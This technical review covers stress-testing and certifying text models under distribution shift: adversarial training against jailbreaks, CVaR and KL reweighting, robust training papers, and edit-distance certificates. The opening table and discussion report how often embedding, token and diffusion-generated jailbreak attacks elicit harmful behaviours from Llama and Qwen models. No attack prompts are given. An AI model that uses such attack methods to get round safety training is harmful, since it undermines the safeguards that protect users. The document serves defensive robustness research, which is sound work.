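| Model | Training | At least one attack succeeds | Diffusion attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
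| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | No adversarial training | 100% | 98% | 66% |
| | Embedding attacks | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| | Embedding and token attacks | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| | Diffusion prompts only | 88% | 23% | 54% |
| | DAT | 36% | 32% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | No adversarial training | 100% | 99% | 75% |
| | Embedding attacks | 93% | 92% | 54% |
| | Embedding and token attacks | 75% | 75% | 39% |
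| | DAT | 18% | 14% | 46% |

DAT greatly reduced the share of behaviours that any attack could elicit, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The diffusion attack was by far the strongest against the models trained on embedding attacks, alone or combined with token attacks. DAT's training prompts were generated in the same way as this attack's prompts, so part of its advantage may come from training on the type of attack that dominates the test. Training on diffusion prompts without embedding attacks left the Llama model vulnerable to random changes to the prompt, which succeeded for 88% of behaviours.

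Prompt selection also mattered. When Hu and colleagues adjusted the models to answer harmless requests equally often, the model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted the diffusion attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective. Keeping the most effective prompts is a crude version of the exponential weighting in the Sinkhorn kernel, with the diffusion model as the reference.

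However, the prompts do not lie in a Wasserstein ball, because the diffusion model starts from a response instead of an original prompt, so there is no ground cost to limit. Hu and colleagues also set the radius of the embedding attack to infinity and limited only its number of steps. The results would therefore be hard to use as a stress test with a stated radius. The test does avoid the usual problem with labels, because a harmful response counts as a failure whatever the prompt means.

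DAT does have a bound of another kind. Suppose the robust loss (the loss after the worst embedding attack) never exceeds M in absolute value. Suppose also that the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for a given harmful response differs from the true one by at most ε on average in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any set of prompts). Then the average robust loss on the diffusion model's prompts is within 2Mε of the average on real ones. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2.

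This bound covers the average over harmful prompts as they naturally occur, not the worst distribution in a set. It also requires ε, which is hard to obtain because the true distribution of prompts is unknown. The bound applies to all the prompts the diffusion model generates, but Hu and colleagues trained only on the most effective 1.6% of them.

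## What do tests that reweight texts, rather than change them, show?

A tester can also leave every text as it is and change only how much each one counts. This requires neither a distance between texts nor a check that the labels still hold, both of which the tests described so far need because they change texts. If a model does badly on complaints about late deliveries, for example, its average loss rises when such complaints make up more of the data. The worst case depends on how far the weights may move from those under P.

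### Two ways to limit the weights

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, caps each text's weight separately. At level α, no text may count for more than 1/α times its share under P. The worst distribution gives this maximum weight to the texts with the highest losses until the weights add up to 1, so the CVaR is the average loss over the fraction α of texts with the highest losses. Suppose eight equally likely texts have losses of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 8. Their mean loss is 2.5. At α = 1/4, the last two texts can each have half the weight, so the CVaR is 6.

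*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses an equivalent formula:

$$\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\,\ell-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, every t from 2 to 4 gives 6, and any other t gives a higher value. As with the transport penalty λ, a poor choice of t still gives a valid upper bound.

A limit on the CVaR also limits the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a share α of P, even if nobody named the subgroup in advance. No quarter of the eight texts has an average loss above 6. If we knew only that losses are never negative and average 2.5, a quarter of the texts could average 10. But the CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that, in the worst case, it takes about 1/α times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

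A Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball instead contains every Q whose relative entropy with respect to P, the average of log(Q/P) under Q, is at most κ. If we charge a price τ per unit of relative entropy, the calculation used for the Sinkhorn kernel gives the worst case

$$Q^*(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{\ell(x)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell(X)/\tau}\big].$$

KLDPO weights its training examples this way. For a fixed radius, the worst-case loss is the lowest value of τκ + τ log Z over all τ > 0. The table shows the result for the eight texts.

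| Price τ | Relative entropy | Weight on the text with loss 8 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 40% | 4.41 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 74% | 6.54 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 97% | 7.87 |

Spreading the weight evenly over a share α of the texts gives a relative entropy of log(1/α). A ball of radius log 4, or about 1.39, therefore contains CVaR's worst-case distribution at α = 1/4. But the ball's worst case is higher than CVaR's, at about 7.2, because the ball doesn't cap individual weights and one text can receive 84% of the total.

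### Which failures reweighting can find

The texts in a reweighted test set keep their original labels, so the test avoids the false errors that come from edits such as inserting "not". Reweighting adds no new texts, though, so on a finite test set it can show where the model is weak but can't find new failures. If no review in the test set has a typo, no set of weights will show how typos affect the model.

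With a 0-or-1 loss, reweighting individual texts doesn't distinguish between models with the same error rate. If the error rate is e, the CVaR is the smaller of e/α and 1. A model that errs on 5% of texts has a worst-case error rate of 50% at α = 0.1, whether its errors are scattered or all concern late deliveries. The worst case in a KL ball also depends only on e. To tell such models apart, the tester must use a graded loss or reweight whole groups of texts.

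If P is a language model that gives every string some probability, the ball includes distributions Q that favour texts nobody has collected. The tester can search for the worst of these, Q*, with the same KL-penalised reinforcement learning that can train a rewriter. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) gives the KL-penalised objective as the usual one for training language models on human feedback. If the reward is the tested model's loss and a penalty of weight τ keeps the generator close to P, the best possible generator is exactly Q*. The tester can estimate the generator's relative entropy by averaging log Q(x) − log P(x) over generated texts. The average loss on these texts gives a lower bound on the worst case at that radius, under the same conditions as for a rewriter.

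A KL ball can also make rare failures common. Suppose the texts that cause errors have a total probability of one in a million under P. A radius of about 1.06 is enough to raise this to 10%, whereas CVaR at α = 0.1 would raise it only to one in 100,000. But the generator, like a rewriter, may never sample these texts. The radius also doesn't show how much a text differs from ordinary ones, because it depends only on the probabilities the language model assigns.

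### Why the worst sentences may be the wrong target

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found that training against the worst single sentences can ruin a language model. They wanted a model that would predict restaurant reviews well even if most of its training text was news. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news scored 43. Both training sets contained the same 500,000 review sentences, so the added news made the predictions worse.

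The usual loss of a language model on a sentence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The sentences with the highest loss therefore include many ungrammatical ones, which should have low probability under a good model. Training against the worst share of sentences, α, makes the model give these invalid sentences more probability at the expense of valid ones. With α = 0.2, perplexity on reviews exceeded 80 for every mixture of reviews and news.

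Oren and colleagues fixed this by reweighting topics instead of sentences. They automatically sorted the training sentences into ten topics by the words they contained. A topic's weight could rise to at most 1/α times its original share, but the mix of sentences within the topic stayed the same. Suppose the eight texts above form four topics with losses of (1, 8), (1, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 2). The worst quarter is then the first topic, so its average loss is 4.5 instead of 6.

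Some topics are harder to predict than others, however good the model is. Oren and colleagues therefore fitted a simple model to each topic, which predicted each word from the previous one, and subtracted its loss from the main model's loss. Without this correction, training focused almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews. Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, the corrected topic-level training lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on reviews and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

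These figures measure performance on two chosen shifts, although the training targeted a worst case. A stress test would report the highest loss over all permitted topic mixtures. It would involve the same choice between reweighting sentences and reweighting topics, because the worst texts in a test set may be garbled or mislabelled.

### A language model as the adversary

Reweighting by topic helps only if the topics match the model's weaknesses. Instead of using topics, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a second language model, the adversary, to represent the worst-case distribution. The adversary was a six-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture, and it assigned a probability to each text together with its label. Training pushed it towards the worst-case distribution within a KL ball, P·exp(ℓ/τ)/Z, while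 the classifier learned to do well on the texts to which the adversary gave more weight.

Michel and colleagues trained the classifier only on real examples because they were concerned that the adversary could generate unrealistic texts, which would teach the classifier the wrong thing. They weighted each example by the probability the adversary gave it, divided by the probability the adversary's initial version gave it. The method therefore has the same limit as other reweighting of a finite data set.

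In their main experiment, they added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative film reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier could then do well by checking for "so ," and ignoring the rest of the review. The test reviews fall into four groups, by sentiment and by whether they begin with "so ,".

| Training method | Accuracy on the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.15% | 95.09% |
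| Worst topics | 5.18% | 95.00% |
| KL weights without an adversary model | 28.11% | 92.45% |
| Adversary model | 34.98% | 84.21% |
| Known groups | 67.71% | 77.91% |

The model failed almost completely on one group, despite an average accuracy of 95.09%. Topic-level training barely helped, probably because the topics did not match the four groups. The adversary helped more, but it lowered average accuracy by about 11 points, and its result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.39 points. A smaller adversary did at least as well, with 43.68% on the worst group, even though its perplexity on the reviews was over four times higher. An adversary can apparently provide useful weights without being able to write convincing text.

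Michel and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect toxic tweets. They grouped the tweets by label and by variety of English, which another classifier had predicted. On a set of 25,000 tweets, the adversary raised worst-group accuracy from 53.19% to 69.06% and barely changed average accuracy. On a set of 100,000, it raised worst-group accuracy from 19.57% to 30.25%, but the standard deviation was about 10 points.

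Accuracy on the worst group is the lowest accuracy possible on any mixture of the groups, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies. But the tester has to know the groups. For cases where the groups are unknown, Michel and colleagues used the adversaries as a test. They compared versions of a classifier by their highest loss under any of the adversaries saved during training. They excluded adversaries with an estimated relative entropy above log 10, a limit that lets an adversary put all its weight on any 10% of the texts. On the film reviews, choosing the version with the best average accuracy gave 0% accuracy on the worst validation group. Choosing with the adversaries gave about 31%, and choosing with known groups gave about 51%.

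### Robust training since 2025

Distributionally Robust Token Optimization (DRTO), from Jin and colleagues, reweights parts of a model's own responses instead of its inputs. It builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which rewards a model for individual tokens as well as for the finished response. DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans, at tokens the model gave low probability, and gives more weight to the spans with the highest training loss. One version uses a KL ball of radius 0.01, which in effect adds about 0.14 standard deviations of the span losses to their mean. The other uses the chi-squared divergence with a radius of 0.1, which adds about 0.32. Both additions are small, so neither version prepares the model for a large shift.

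Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and a Qwen model of the same size on programming. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, accuracy was 18.0% with RTO, 22.4% with the chi-squared version and only 18.8% with the KL version. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the KL version did better, scoring 40.54% compared with 37.84% for RTO. Simple fine-tuning on example solutions also reached 40.54%, and DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, reached 40.93%.

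Each result comes from a single training run, and the gain of 4.4 points on MATH-500 is 22 of 500 problems. The largest gain in mathematics, 5.5 points, was on GSM8K, the benchmark that Jin and colleagues consider closest to the training data. On a Spanish translation of GSM8K, the gains were 0.8 and 1.6 points. The method may therefore improve training in general more than it protects against distribution shift. Jin and colleagues measure accuracy on fixed benchmarks, not on a worst case, and they acknowledge that DRTO offers no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

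*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for good instructions, giving more weight to tasks where the predicted score is low. One language model proposes an instruction for a task, and ChatGPT follows it. Across 32 tasks, mean accuracy rose from 71.9% with the original search method to 75.6%. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks and fell on 6.

The paper's larger claims don't match its own results. For rewriting text formally, the abstract reports a rise from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but the per-task results show a rise from 63% to 68%. For debugging code, the abstract reports a gain of about 25 points, but the per-task results show a gain of 10. Li also describes a KL ball, but the implementation uses a Wasserstein ball. Many entries in the comparison under distribution shift are blank.

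The per-task results can still serve as a small stress test over tasks. The lowest accuracy on any task is 15% for both methods, and the average over each method's worst eight tasks falls slightly with the robust search, from 34.0% to 33.1%. The robust search raised mean accuracy but did not improve accuracy on the worst tasks, which it was meant to protect.

Other recent training methods also put more weight on the tail. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reweights adversarial examples within a divergence ball so that training focuses on the most harmful attacks. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model to serve a range of CVaR levels and compares methods at levels not used in training. This comparison tests the tail directly, but only on fixed benchmarks.

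### Measuring the tail of a fixed test set

In 2024, Yu and colleagues observed that evaluation under distribution shift received much less attention than new training methods. A more recent evaluation, *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), reports a worst case over reweighted texts. *SHARP* tested eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language-model judges rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and a formula combined the ratings into one risk score. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The main result for each model is its CVaR at α = 0.05, the average score on its worst 45 or so prompts.

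The tail scores range from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, while the mean scores range from 0.16 to 2.15. The two measures rank the eleven models almost identically. The only exception is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 compared with 0.46) but a higher tail score (3.78 compared with 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, and in their abstract they mention models with similar averages and more than twofold differences in the tail. The summary scores contain no such pair.

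Judging errors also matter more in the tail than in the mean, because the prompts with the highest scores tend to be those that the judges rated too harshly, much as the sentences with the highest loss tend to be ungrammatical. Abhishek and colleagues caution that the scores are not rates of real-world harm and that a model can get a low score by refusing to answer.

How unevenly a model performs across a benchmark is easier to measure than its worst case. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, divided 19 benchmarks into groups of questions to which a model responds similarly, then used a measure called HARMONY to see how evenly the performance of 36 models was spread over these groups. When they removed questions from overrepresented groups, accuracy on the more uneven benchmarks changed substantially. HARMONY measures whether an average represents the whole benchmark,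 not how bad the worst group is. If the groups are of equal size, a model that fails equally often in each gets a perfect score, however high its failure rate.

A modest change in the mix of groups can also break a guarantee that holds only on average. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied models that can decline to answer, with a rule meant to keep the average risk below a chosen limit. When the mix of groups shifted mildly, the risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Their alternative enforces the limit separately for every group in a user-defined hierarchy. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, two of the three models could meet these stricter limits only by declining every question.

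## What can be proved about a text model under distribution shift?

Most proofs about text models cover one text at a time and show that the model's answer stays the same for every text within a few edits of it. The duality argument turns these proofs into a bound that holds for every distribution within a given average number of edits of the original distribution.

### A bound that every model satisfies

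Suppose that labels stay fixed and that changing a text takes at least one edit. If Q is within distance δ of P, some coupling turns P into Q with an average of at most δ edits per text, so texts that change make up at most a fraction δ of the probability. The loss on the other texts stays the same, so the error rate rises by at most δ.

This bound requires no knowledge of the model, so a certificate is useful only if it is tighter. In the four-reviews example, the bound is 75% at an average of 0.75 edits, while the true worst case is 62.5%. For a model with an error rate of 5%, it reaches 100% at an average of 0.95 edits per text. The bound is exact if every text the model gets right is one edit away from an error, so proving a tighter one requires showing that some of these texts need more than one edit.

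Let r(x) be a number of edits within which a proof shows that the model's correct answer on x cannot change. An error on x then takes at least r(x) + 1 edits. If e is the error rate under P, the dual formula gives, for any transport price λ ≥ 0,

$$\text{error under }Q\ \le\ e+\lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max\big(0,\ 1-\lambda(r(X)+1)\big)\big],$$

where the expectation counts only texts that the model classifies correctly. At λ = 1, the right-hand side is e + δ, the bound that every model satisfies. A lower λ gives a better bound if enough texts have a proof for one edit or more.

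### Bounding the effect of one edit

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, computes r(x) from the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If one edit changes the margin by at most G, a text with a margin of 2.5G keeps its label under any two edits.

LipsLev calculates G by multiplying together one factor for each layer of the network. The intermediate layers contain sequences of vectors, so it uses a version of edit distance for vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference. The first layer turns each character into its embedding, so one edit changes the result by at most the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer combines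 several neighbouring vectors, using a separate weight matrix for each, and multiplies the distance by at most the sum of the sizes of these matrices. The last layer adds up the vectors and computes the class scores, which contributes one more factor. If the factors are 1.5, 2 and 1, for example, G is 3, and a margin of 7 guarantees that two edits cannot change the answer.

Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, a normally trained network had 87.2% accuracy but a G of 129, and LipsLev certified none of the sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own factor during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. With this change, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 66.6%, and LipsLev certified 7.2% of the sentences for one edit.

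The best-known results are for AG-News, a collection of short news items in four topics. A network with one convolutional layer, which read the text character by character, classified 74.80% of 1,000 test items correctly. LipsLev proved that the network would still classify 38.80% of the items correctly after any single-character edit, and 13.93% after any two edits.

These figures imply that 36.00% of the items are correct but have no proof, so each might fail after one edit. Another 24.87% need at least two edits to fail, and 13.93% need at least three. In the worst case consistent with the proofs, an adversary uses the budget on these groups in that order. The table shows the accuracy that remains. This report calculated these bounds from the published figures, and they are not results from the paper.

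| Average character edits | Any model with this test score | LipsLev | Checking every single edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 55.9% |
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 31.8% | 43.4% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 9.2% | 18.4% |

LipsLev doesn't improve on the basic bound until the average budget exceeds 0.36 edits, because up to that point the budget can go entirely to items without a proof. For the last column, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used brute force, running the network on every text within one edit of each item. They found that 62.07% of the items survive any single edit, so LipsLev failed to find a proof for many items that are safe. But brute force took 29 seconds per item, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev, and checking all pairs of edits was not feasible.

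In the same paper, an attack called Charmer reduced accuracy to 46.47% with at most two edits per item. The attack's successes require an average of about 0.44 edits, which is within a budget of 0.5. Assuming that no edit changes the correct topic, the worst-case accuracy on these items at that budget is therefore between 43.4% and 46.5%. An attack and an exhaustive check can together determine the worst case quite precisely, at least for a small network and a small budget.

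The certificates are stronger for a collection of fake and genuine news articles. One network classified 95.90% of 1,000 articles correctly, and LipsLev certified 88.93% for one edit, 75.97% for two and 56.33% for three. The same calculation guarantees an accuracy of at least 54.3% at an average of one character edit per article, where the basic bound gives no guarantee. Longer texts are probably easier to certify because one character matters less in them. In both AG-News and SST-2, the certified texts were longer on average than the others.

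### Voting over shortened texts

LipsLev's proof relies on the structure of the network, whereas randomised smoothing, an older approach, works with any classifier. It makes many randomly altered copies of each input, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

CERT-ED (Huang et al., 2024) makes the copies by deleting each word with a fixed probability p. Changing r words can lower the winning label's expected share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the answer is safe if the winner's lead is at least 2(1 − pʳ). With p = 0.9, a lead of 50 percentage points guarantees that the answer won't change after any two edits, and even a unanimous vote extends that guarantee to only six.

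Huang and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer that they trained further on shortened texts. With 90% of words deleted, the median certified radius was six word edits for emails from a spam collection, the highest value possible at that deletion rate, and two for IMDB film reviews. Voting over 1,000 copies lowered accuracy from 98.02% to 97.81% on the emails and from 93.47% to 88.26% on the reviews.

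These certificates are statistical because Huang and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 4,000 copies of each text. At their 95% confidence level, up to 5% of the certificates may be false on average. A tester who uses them in the formula above should add up to 5 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, or use more copies and a stricter confidence level.

### Randomising each input once

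A bound on average accuracy doesn't require a separate certificate for every text. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove one for a model that randomises each input once and answers on the basis of that single copy. Let S(x) be the distribution of random copies of x. The proof needs a function ψ that limits the total variation between S(x) and S(z):

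$$\mathrm{TV}\big(S(x),S(z)\big)\ \le\ \psi\big(c(x,z)\big).$$

The function must be concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, and must never decrease.

The ground cost between examples with different labels is infinite, so the optimal coupling of P and Q pairs only examples with the same label. For a pair (x, z), the model's probabilities of answering correctly differ by at most the total variation distance between the copies, which is at most ψ(c(x,z)). The accuracies under P and Q therefore differ by at most the average of ψ(c(x,z)) over all pairs. Because ψ is concave, this average is at most ψ of the average cost, by Jensen's inequality. The average cost is at most δ, so accuracy falls by at most ψ(δ).

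For images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, ψ(d) is $\operatorname{erf}\big(d/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where erf is the error function. An average shift of half a standard deviation can then reduce accuracy by at most about 20 points. The proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the model, and the test needs only one run per image. Kumar and colleagues certified a distribution of CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds. Their work covers adversarial attacks and changes in colour, brightness and saturation, but not text.

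*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a certificate similar to that of Sinha and colleagues, which requires a limit L on how fast the gradient of the loss changes. For a loss between 0 and M, averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ guarantees a limit of 2M/σ², even for networks with ReLU units. This noise needs continuous inputs, so for text it would have to be added to embeddings.

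### The same argument for tokens

Random masking gives text a suitable ψ. The rest of this argument is derived from Kumar and colleagues' theorem and is not itself a result from the literature.

Keep each token with probability q, independently, and replace the others with a mask symbol. Suppose x and z have the same length and differ at k positions. If we mask the same positions in both, the copies are identical unless at least one of the k differing tokens survives. That happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is therefore a limit on the total variation. It is also a concave function of k, so for an average Hamming distance of δ,

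$$\text{accuracy under }Q\ \ge\ \text{accuracy under }P-\big(1-(1-q)^{\delta}\big).$$

For example, at q = 0.1 and δ = 2, accuracy falls by at most 19 points. If the shift changes four tokens in half the texts and none in the others, the limit before applying Jensen's inequality is half of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 17.2 points, so the inequality raises the limit by only 1.8 points.

The table shows the largest possible fall in accuracy, in percentage points. If the model keeps every token, any change makes the copies completely different, and the lowest valid concave ψ gives the basic bound of δ.

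| Average token changes | Keep all | Keep 50% | Keep 20% | Keep 10% | Keep 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 29.3 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 36 | 19 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 96.9 | 67.2 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

Deleting tokens instead of masking them extends the bound to insertions and deletions. Suppose texts x and z share a sequence of tokens, and x has a other tokens and z has b. If we use the same random choices for the shared tokens in both texts, and one random number to decide whether each text loses all its extra tokens, then both texts lose all their extra tokens with probability (1 − q)^max(a, b) and become identical. The edit distance is at least max(a, b), so the same formula holds when δ is an average edit distance. Huang and colleagues prove the same limit for single texts when the only edits are substitutions.

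### The price in accuracy

The bound starts from the accuracy of the randomised model, which may be much lower than the original model's. Huang and colleagues masked 90% of words and measured an accuracy of 97.65% on the spam collection and 86.87% on the film reviews. But they measured this by voting over 1,000 copies, and the bound for distributions requires the accuracy on a single copy.

The certified radii suggest how large the difference is. For film reviews with 90% of words deleted, the median radius is two, which means that the winning label leads by roughly 38 to 54 percentage points on the median review. Since there are two possible labels, it wins on only about 70% to 80% of the copies. If the average accuracy on one copy is 75%, the guaranteed accuracy at two word edits is 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the median email, one label wins on at least 97% of copies. A spam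 filter with 95% accuracy on single copies would still have at least 76% accuracy at an average of two word edits and 54% at five.

Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is harder because it can depend on a single word, such as "not". Masking provides a guarantee by preventing the model from relying on any particular word, so it works best when the evidence is spread across the text. The randomised model also has to be the one deployed, because the proof does not cover the model that reads complete texts.

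### Whether the ball contains the deployment distribution

An upper bound holds in deployment only if the ball centred on the test sample has a radius large enough to cover both sampling error and any later shift.

For continuous data, sampling error alone can require a large radius. In $d > 2$ dimensions, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between a sample of $n$ points and a source with a density typically shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data.

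Discrete data looks easier. Tameling, Sommerfeld and Munk (2018), in *Empirical optimal transport on countable metric spaces*, study distributions on a countable set of points, where the relevant condition is

$$\sum_x d(x,x_0)^p\sqrt{P(x)}\ <\ \infty$$

for some reference point x₀. When it holds, the order-p distance between the sample and the source shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2p)}$. For order 1 this is 1/√n, so halving the distance takes only four times as much data, whatever the dimension.

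Texts up to a maximum length form a finite set, so the condition always holds for them, but the sum can still be very large. For order 1, the expected distance is at most the sum divided by √n. Suppose there are a million equally likely texts, each ten edits from the reference text. The sum is then 10,000, and a test set of 10,000 texts gives a limit of 100 edits, although no two of the texts can be more than 20 edits apart. Reducing the limit to one edit would require 100 million texts, or about 100 copies of each. The fast rate applies only once most texts have appeared many times, and most real texts longer than a few words appear once.

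If 95% of new messages are missing from the sample, the distance between the sample and the distribution of new messages is at least 0.95, because each missing message is at least one edit from every text in the sample. For film reviews as long as those in IMDB, the nearest review in the sample is probably more than 100 word edits away. At that radius, even the 10% masking bound allows accuracy to fall by more than 99.9 points.

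The ball can be centred on the source P instead of the sample, so its radius has to cover only the shift from P to Q. Kumar and colleagues do this, and use the sample only to estimate the randomised model's accuracy under P, with a standard confidence interval for a proportion. The same approach works for the dual bound. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and λ is fixed in advance, each text's penalised maximum is also between 0 and 1, so an ordinary confidence limit applies to the average. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 points for 1,000 texts and 1.2 points for 10,000, regardless of the length of the texts or the size of the vocabulary.

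### Choosing a radius from observed shifts

The average change per input is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance, so a tester with pairs of original and altered texts can estimate a radius by counting edits. Suppose a company corrects 1,000 messages typed on phones, making 1,800 word edits. The distance between the corrected and uncorrected messages is at most 1.8 edits. The tester could also measure the model's error rate on the uncorrected messages directly, but the certificate adds a guarantee for every other shift of the same average size, such as next year's typing errors.

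Many shifts, such as a change of topic, don't come with pairs. Tameling and colleagues give a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution and apply it to microscope images, where the points are positions on a pixel grid. With whole texts, even two samples from the same source would be far apart, because hardly any text appears in both. A tester can instead compare a simple feature, such as the number of misspelt words per message. A word edit changes this number by at most one, so the order-1 distance between the two distributions of misspelling counts is at most the distance between the distributions of texts. If the average number of misspellings rises from 0.5 to 2, any radius below 1.5 word edits is too small. The true distance may be much larger, since the messages may also differ in other ways.

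Accuracy can be guaranteed under some shifts without limiting their size. LipsLev's networks convert capital letters to lower case before reading a text, so no change in capitalisation can affect their accuracy. Kumar and colleagues do something similar for images by choosing the random changes so that a shift in hue leaves the distribution of copies unchanged, which makes the certified accuracy the same at every distance.

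Without data on the shift, the tester can fix an acceptable accuracy and solve for the radius, much as Blanchet and colleagues look for the smallest harmful shift. If a model has 90% accuracy on single copies and 10% of tokens are kept, the guaranteed accuracy stays above 80% up to an average of one edit and above 70% up to about 2.1 edits. A topic change that rewrites most of each text would need a far larger radius.

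### How far certificates reach in model size

LipsLev covers only convolutional networks, and adding layers reduced both its ordinary and certified accuracy. Transformers are harder because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible input vectors. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews modified forms of attention and describes constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open problem. One modified form compares tokens by distance instead of by dot product, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant still grows with the length of the text, roughly in proportion to √n log n for n tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that a proof about character edits must also cover the tokenizer.

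Randomised smoothing has no such limit, because its proofs treat the model as a black box. Recent work has mostly tried to improve its accuracy or reduce the compute it needs. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses adaptable deletion rates. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models for single inputs. It filters the text to keep its main content, then computes the certified radius on the filtered text. To use this radius in a bound for average edits, a tester would have to know how much one edit to the original can change the filtered text.

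*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take images and text and write free-form answers. It checks the answers automatically so that they can be certified. It reports that smoothing usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of random copies per input, which is impractical for large models, and studies how the certificate weakens with fewer copies. Certifying 10,000 prompts with 100,000 copies each would take a billion runs of the model, while the bound that uses one random copy per prompt would take only 10,000.

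That bound applies to a language model of any size, as long as each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. The obstacle is that much of the prompt has to be deleted. A model that sees only 10% of the words in a request for code is unlikely to write the right program. Keeping half the words would still leave most requests unclear, and one edit per prompt could then lower the score by up to 50 points. A second model may fill the gaps before the main model answers, and the proof still holds because the second model sees only the randomised text. But the second model can't restore a detail that appeared only in a deleted word. Heavy deletion is more realistic for a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the language model, if harmful prompts contain as much repeated evidence as spam does.
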